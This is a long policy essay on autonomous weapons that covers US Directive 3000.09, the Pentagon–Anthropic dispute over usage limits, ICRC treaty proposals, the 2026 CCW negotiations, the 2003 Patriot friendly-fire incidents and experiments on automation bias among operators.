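The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels no fear or anger and takes no revenge for a dead comrade. Arkin proposed software called an ethical governor, which would check each planned attack against encoded rules and block any that broke them. He argued that machines need only perform better than people, not perfectly, and cited a 2006 US Army survey of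 troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The appeal for predictability is that a machine would apply its rules the same way throughout a long battle.

Ramos describes making a decision under such conditions. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, when intercepted radio traffic suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. His story supports Arkin less than it seems to, because the reports he had all agreed, and a machine unaffected by stress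 might also have fired on the basis of them.

The main objection to Arkin is that a machine with a bad target profile will apply it consistently, in every copy. The ethical governor can block an attack on a civilian only if the sensors and software have already recognised the person as a civilian, which is the hard part. Ramos's example is a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Arkin concedes much of this, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet his standard. Unlike a frightened rifleman, a drone operator in a shelter far from the fighting is in no personal danger and can wait, though the operator may still be tired. This arrangement provides part of what Arkin wants from a robot while leaving a person to approve the attack.

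### Jamming and speed

Another argument for delegation is that live supervision will often be impossible. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies the link to the operator as the weakness that nearly all of today's uncrewed systems share. Jamming, hills and distance can all cut the link, as drone crews in Ukraine have found. Supervision also takes many people. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small drone needs a team of three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. An army that wants to use thousands of drones at once cannot staff them this way. CSIS also sees a disadvantage in waiting, because Russia is meanwhile learning from its use of autonomous drones.

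The older version of the argument is based on speed, and the Phalanx is its best example. Its crew has seconds to react, so it can choose only between automatic fire and no defence.

An attack drone does not necessarily need the same freedom. A ship's defenders cannot choose when a missile comes, but people who launch a drone to look for lorries choose the time and can usually spare a minute. The Phalanx also has very narrow limits and a crew on the spot who can turn it off. Where jamming is a risk, an operator can pick the target while the link still works and let the weapon finish the attack without it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could adjust the drones'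 flight and complete the strikes after the signal was lost.

This works only if the signal lasts until a person has found a target. If it fails earlier, the drone can either search alone or give up. Giving up is safer, but it lets an enemy with enough jammers defeat the whole fleet, and commanders who are losing a war will be reluctant to accept that. Commanders can therefore still keep supervision under jamming, but they lose attacks by doing so, and the loss is greatest where the fighting is worst.

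### Orders given in advance

Commanders have long given orders to people they would not be able to reach later, such as submarine captains and raiding parties. The philosopher Susannah Kate Devitt has proposed a similar approach for autonomous weapons, which she calls an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can use an advance care directive to record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work out beforehand, with lawyers and intelligence staff, what the weapon may do in a range of circumstances, and would take responsibility for the result.

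Setting limits in advance has advantages over making a hurried decision at a screen. The people who set the limits have time to think and can argue with one another. They also leave a record of what the commander intended, which investigators of a mistaken strike would otherwise have to reconstruct.

A weapon can apply only the conditions that its makers managed to express as sensor measurements. It can't recognise that its orders failed to anticipate the present situation, as a doctor can with a patient's advance directive or a submarine captain can with sealed orders. "Attack armoured vehicles on this road until 06:00" translates fairly well into a target profile, a boundary and a time limit. "Stop if the enemy is no longer a threat to the bridge" may be closer to what the commander wants, but it is much harder to express in measurements. Advance orders therefore cover only the measurable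 part of the commander's intention, and commanders have to account for the rest by keeping the area and duration so small that little can change.

### What American policy requires

US policy is closer to delegation within limits than to universal supervision. Its central document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The department deliberately left this phrase open. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The directive also sets limits beforehand by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within the period and area the commander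 intended, or else to stop or seek further input from an operator.

Under the directive, anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must either pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular system and that the new text was "not a major policy change". The directive also does not require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before that revision. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements.

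Pentagon spokespeople describe the policy as stricter than this. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the directive, which sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. It may still be a fair account of practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon under full delegation, and thinks the natural reading of the policy is that none has been authorised.

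Military doctrine has begun to move away from that practice. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised guide to choosing targets. The guide is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guide says a person initiates actions in today's systems, and it foresees others in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a change from semi-autonomous to supervised autonomous weapons. It also suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The guide acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

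On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". On a literal reading, a Harpy over enemy territory does not meet that definition, because nobody can correct it. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions, which is the kind of performance testers find hardest to establish. The new directive will determine whether the Pentagon applies these definitions to weapons.

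The deadline passed on 3 September. Late that month, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the Pentagon had not released the revision, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The article also reported that the United States had the words "predictable" and "reliable" cut from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, which hints at the administration's thinking.

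The directive's drafters have to decide what counts as the weapon. CSIS wants the directive to cover targeting software as well as the drones it commands, because software that assigns targets to a hundred drones is making the selection that the directive is supposed to govern. Limits on each drone may also not be enough, because even if a commander restricts every drone to one attack in a small area, the software could send one after another at the same kind of wrong target.

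Congress may settle part of this by law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same undefined phrase the directive uses. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor. In the House, support for a new Autonomous Warfare Command was in doubt in early December after signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

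Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that command on 30 September. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), its purpose is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) lists the Pentagon's target dates of 7 January 2027 for a commander nominee and 1 October for first operations, but none for the overdue directive.

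Delegation within limits needs an organisation that checks the limits, and there are signs that the Pentagon has limited capacity to do so. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, only some of the projects are weapons, and several were at an early stage. Still, a commander who sets limits for an unsupervised weapon depends on someone having observed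 how it behaved in earlier use.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, came into open conflict over who may set limits. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

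Anthropic argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, that the law and its own policies already covered the matter, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

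The Pentagon has a good argument that it, not a supplier, should set the limits. A supplier does not see the operation, the intelligence or the alternatives, and a commander who fears that a company might withdraw a system in the middle of a war faces a new kind of unpredictability. But requiring that use be "lawful" does little to address concerns about reliability, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review and the department can rewrite the directive. If the Pentagon had no such use in mind, the clause against it would have restricted the department little in 2026. The clause would have mattered later, for the completely autonomous systems anticipated in the targeting guide.

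The difficulty of testing a general-purpose language model also supports Anthropic's caution. Engineers can test the few speeds and courses that trigger a Phalanx, but a language model accepts almost any input, so nobody can list in advance the conditions in which it will fail. A false positive rate measured on one task may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are also to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, observes that the memorandum leaves open who decides what such systems may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to have that authority. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, asks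 how the country gains from losing the technology of one of the leading AI companies. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the designation. The federal appeals court in Washington later ruled for the Pentagon, as C4ISRNET reported around the start of October. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported later that month that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

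## The case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants governments to set many of the limits on autonomous weapons by treaty, while supporters of delegation would leave those limits to the armed force that uses the weapon. The treaty would ban the weapons for which the ICRC thinks no commander could set adequate limits: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

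### Weapons whose effects users cannot foresee

A weapon would break the first rule by design if nobody could direct it at a military target even in normal use. Another weapon might break the rule only in some settings, as a warship's guns might in a busy harbour. Its owner could keep it but not use it in those settings.

The ICRC's main candidates for a ban based on design are weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and some swarms, in which drones react to one another and the group may behave in unplanned ways. If the software keeps learning, the weapon differs somewhat from the one the commander assessed by the time it attacks. Users could at best predict how likely a complex swarm is to behave in particular ways, and the ICRC doubts that this would let a commander limit the effects as the law requires.

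As it stands, the argument about swarms would also count against artillery, because shells scatter too. Gunners allow for this by working out where nearly all the shells will land and checking who is there. Probabilities become a problem when nobody knows them, or when the area is so large that civilians are bound to be in it. An image-recognition program that engineers froze before deployment, so that it no longer learns, may have neither problem, even if nobody can say why it mistakes one lorry for a tank and not another. It could still fail the ICRC's test, which requires users to be able to explain the weapon's behaviour as well as predict it.

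The drones in Operation Spiderweb would probably fall outside the ban, because operators had chosen their final targets.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC objects to weapons that target people partly because a target profile cannot capture what makes a person a lawful target, which may depend on an intention or a gesture. This is still an argument about prediction, and better machines might one day weaken it. But the ban would also cover weapons that always behave the same way, such as a sentry gun that fires at everyone who crosses a line.

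One reason for a ban is that the law of war forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm attacking a platoon would keep striking the wounded if it could not recognise them, and a more reliable swarm would leave fewer survivors. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that such weapons would spread beyond war. Criminals and terrorists might acquire them, and so might police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only when absolutely necessary.

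The remaining reason is moral. The ICRC's legal paper does not address ethics, but its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, put ethics first in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026. In the ICRC's text of the appeal, they warn that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Anyone who accepts this would object even to a machine that recognised surrender better than any soldier. Ronald Arkin would reply that banning such a machine would lead to more deaths, and the legal argument works against this reply only while machines are worse at the task than people.

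The ICRC's rule would forbid only weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. People would still die under this rule, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines similarly does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

### Restrictions on the remaining weapons

The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. The law also allows attacks on objects that become military through their use, location or intended purpose, such as a lorry an army has borrowed. But these may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

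The treaty would also limit how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it makes, and would confine it to places without civilians. An operator would have to be able to supervise and stop it "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC therefore does not demand supervision in every case. The treaty might allow a Harpy with such a mechanism if there were no civilians anywhere in its search area, but its crew would struggle to guarantee that.

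An army could not escape these duties by choosing a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise. The ICRC thinks the existing duty of precaution may already require an army to use a slower weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person step in to prevent civilian harm.

The joint appeal does not call for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, does not call for one either, but it goes further than the ICRC. It wants to require "meaningful human control" in addition to compliance with the law of war (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A weapon with foreseeable and lawful effects could still fail that requirement if people had too little say in how it used force. In a statement to the Geneva talks, the coalition urged states to define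 autonomous weapons broadly and "reject the automation of killing" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

### No agreed threshold

There is no agreement on how unpredictable a weapon must be before a ban applies. Government experts argued over this in Geneva on 2 September 2026, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Australia and France wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of such terms. These qualifiers make the requirement easier to accept but don't define what would satisfy it.

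The ICRC's standard requires users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It also requires them to understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how the weapon might err or malfunction where they intend to use it. An academic delegation representing Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that the existing duties of proportionality and precaution presuppose predictability. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want effective drones, supported keeping predictability and reliability in the text and called the wording common sense.

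A vague threshold is a bigger problem in a ban on a type of weapon than in the law-of-war rule against "excessive" civilian deaths, a term that no treaty defines with a number. Commanders apply that rule by judging one attack at a time, but manufacturers need to know in advance what a ban allows them to build. If the threshold is vague, two governments could read the ban in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

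### What an inspector would have to measure

To decide whether a drone complies with the first ban, an inspector would have to ask the crew before each trial what the drone will attack and under what conditions it will go wrong, then count the outcomes they failed to predict. Counting its wrong attacks would measure reliability instead. A drone that made ten wrong attacks in 100 trials, all in conditions the crew had named, would count as more predictable than one that made two that nobody expected. The first might be a worse weapon, but its users could avoid the conditions in which it goes wrong.

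The inspector would then need a pass mark, but a single figure would not be enough because, as the earlier exposure calculation showed, the same drone might be acceptable in a small area and not in a large one. To judge the drone's use as well as its design, the inspector would have to see operational plans, which armies keep secret.

The other proposed rules are easier to check, though none is easy.

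| Proposed rule | What an inspector could examine | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Users can foresee the effects | Crews' forecasts compared with results in trials | Whether the trials resemble the next attack |
| No targeting of people | Target profiles stored in the weapon | Whether the owner later loads a different profile |
| Only objects that are military by nature | The same profiles | Which civilian objects also match them |
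| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | Timers, boundary settings and munitions | Whether a commander sends one weapon after another |
| No civilians present | Plans and surveillance records | Who arrived after activation |
| An operator can stop the weapon | The radio link and the off switch | Whether the link survives jamming |

Nobody is close to appointing such an inspector. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, left the investigation of incidents to each state's "internal mechanisms". According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. Without these, an outsider could still test the weapon but would have little chance of learning whether its software could later change its own behaviour.

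### Existing law and states that would not comply

Russia and others reply that the law of war already covers these weapons, since it forbids any weapon that users cannot direct at a military target or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC agrees, and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But governments disagree about what the existing rules require, and the ICRC wants a treaty to settle this. It also thinks that existing law leaves some humanitarian and ethical questions unanswered. The Russian objection therefore has some merit against the first ban, which would mostly make an existing prohibition explicit, but is much weaker against a ban on targeting people, which would be new.

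Another objection is that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers will not give them up before their rivals do. It answers that the treaty banning them greatly reduced the number of victims, and that bans have worked best when they came before armies had used the weapon. Its examples are certain exploding bullets, which states renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995.

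These precedents fit a ban on targeting people better than a ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ICRC finds that armies now use autonomous weapons mainly against objects. The comparison with blinding lasers is still imperfect, because a government would have to build such a laser to break that ban, while one with drones that recognise vehicles might need only new software to make them recognise people. It could comply for years, then break the ban within days of a war starting. A treaty could still make manufacturers and allies reluctant to help, but an enemy would have little warning of a breach.

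### The Geneva negotiations

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

Its December 2025 draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the targets, duration, area and number of attacks. Weapons were not to significantly change their own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The draft did not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in a January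 consultation noticed that earlier language on both was missing.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text dated 5 June and a draft final report circulated on 7 July. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft by July required adequate predictability and reliability, along with traceability and explainability. But it no longer included the December draft's restriction to military objects, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC urged governments to add both provisions, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

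The text got shorter again in the final week. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, according to another United Nations transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

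Delegates described the result a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch said the elements require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not use the word "predictability", which is consistent with the press report that the United States had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed. France said the missing points included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The group had therefore dropped the provision aimed most directly at weapons that learn during an attack. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

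The agreed wording on human control appears to be "control and human judgment", where the December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment. Italy said people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye had already said that, in its view, the text does not require constant, direct human control. A commander who sets limits and then loses contact with the weapon could plausibly meet that standard.

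The governments wanted different things from the next stage:

- The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control.
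- Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria wanted a binding protocol to come out of it. Panama also favoured a protocol, and suggested that if states merely repeated the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days at most.

Support for negotiations had been growing. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, found that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March session. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. A year earlier, a resolution on the subject had won 156 votes to 5 there, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Voting for "an instrument" does not commit a government to a binding one. At the November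 conference, just over 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty, by Stop Killer Robots' count.

That conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews writes that the United States and Russia had reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a treaty was "still open", while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

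The emphasis on applying existing law is closer to what Washington asked for than to what the ICRC asked for, and a ban on targeting people will be hard to fit under it. Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots mentioned that option before the conference. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against leaving the convention because the states with the most advanced weapons might not follow.

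## Whether supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes

An operator who can stop a weapon makes it more predictable only if they notice its errors and act in time. The Patriot is among the best-documented wartime tests of this, because American and British investigators examined how it shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Each mode led to the loss of one friendly aircraft.

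### The Tornado: an operator approves a wrong identification

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong as a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003.

Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries so that air defences can recognise them as friendly. The Tornado's transponder passed a check before take-off but later failed, most likely because it lost power, and the two airmen did not know. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would therefore have threatened the battery. Programmers had based those criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British inquiry thought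 the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer. The aircraft's faulty transponder could not answer the encrypted query, and nobody had loaded the battery's codes for the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They therefore had little information about what else was in the air.

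The crew had about a minute to decide. According to Scharre, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted its identification and authorised the launch. Both airmen died. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence either.

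The operator's approval added very little to the software's classification. The crew saw a missile symbol on the screen and no transponder reply, but the software had already used the missing reply to produce the symbol. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, conclude that the operators were in the loop but lacked the information to question the system competently.

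### The F/A-18: an order to get ready fires the weapon

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human errors in both cases, says the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired by itself.

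Investigators never fully explained why the interceptor then hit a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker switched on near where the ballistic missile should have been and locked on to the aircraft, which happened to be there. The pilot died. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

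Commanders had added the standby step as a safeguard, but it made this accident possible. In automatic mode, the order that ended standby was also the order to fire, although standby looked like a stage at which a person would approve an attack. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, so having more people involved did not help.

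People did step in after each accident, and Scharre credits them with preventing a run of such accidents, but they were mostly commanders changing the rules after an aircraft had been lost. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view this took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for it to shoot at. Commanders can withdraw an unsupervised weapon in the same way between launches. Live supervision is supposed to allow faster intervention, but it did not save the aircraft in either case.

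### Two in 11 and two in 41,000

Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was one mistake for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that about 60 Patriot batteries took part. They could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two mistakes in that many observations would be a very low error rate.

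A pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly near a Patriot needs something like the figure of one in 20,500, although it includes flights that never came close to a battery. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs the figure of two in 11, which measures how often the symbol is wrong when it appears. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 per cent of the engagements would have been wrong. An operator would then have had much less reason to doubt the software, even though it would have been no better.

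How much supervisors should trust an alarm therefore depends on how many enemies are present, which tests of the weapon cannot measure. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation by crews trained to trust the software was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Neither figure measures how well the supervisors caught mistakes. Investigators would also need to know how many wrong identifications the crews refused to act on, which a list of launches omits. Crews who acted on two false alarms would have caught 80 per cent of the false alarms if they had also rejected eight, and none if they had rejected none. The list also omits some dangerous errors. Soon after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

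### Trained to trust

Hawley had described the danger in a 1992 working paper on automation in air defence. The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War gave the Army great confidence in the system's automatic mode. The Army then cut the crews' training and experience, on the common but mistaken assumption that operators of a more automated system need less skill. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

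The general who asked for Hawley's study wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and that when it fails they need time to understand the situation before they can do anything useful. He regards an automated weapon with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice, and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex system.

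He also thinks specialists can predict very well what kinds of mistakes supervisors will make, but not when or how many. Such predictions help an army design its training and displays, but they are less useful to a commander who has to decide whether a particular crew will catch an error on a given night.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the Patriot crews' failing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they would have done better to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme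 stress, rejected the identification.

Experiments have an advantage over accidents because the researchers know how often the machine was wrong. Some early military experiments in the 2000s simulated a control station where operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Tests of an automated aid for these decisions showed a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the operators' performance. In a related study of Tomahawk mission planning, people used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time.

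*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty also affected the results, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

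A little knowledge may therefore be worse than none, which would be a problem for an army that plans to give its operators a short course. More thorough education seems to work better. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the quality of the advice.

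The difference may not come from training. The cadets had chosen a military career, and fewer than half of the 529 whom the researchers contacted completed the survey. They answered it outside combat, in about 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The design also let participants form their own opinion of the target before they received any advice, a chance the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not have. An operator who sees the machine's label first may find it harder to disagree, so the experiment could understate automation bias in the field.

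By contrast, *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) highlights in *AI for Military Support*, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Explaining the basis of a recommendation reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. These findings are hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers approved targets from an AI system called Lavender within seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

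Civilians using ordinary AI assistants seem more trusting. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a Wharton School experiment in which people followed an assistant's wrong answers about three quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer instead of overriding it.

The Israeli result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer recommends, but general distrust does not make someone a good supervisor. A person who rejects half of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, catches half of the errors but also blocks half of the correct attacks. Supervision improves predictability when people are more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one, and low trust alone does not show that they are.

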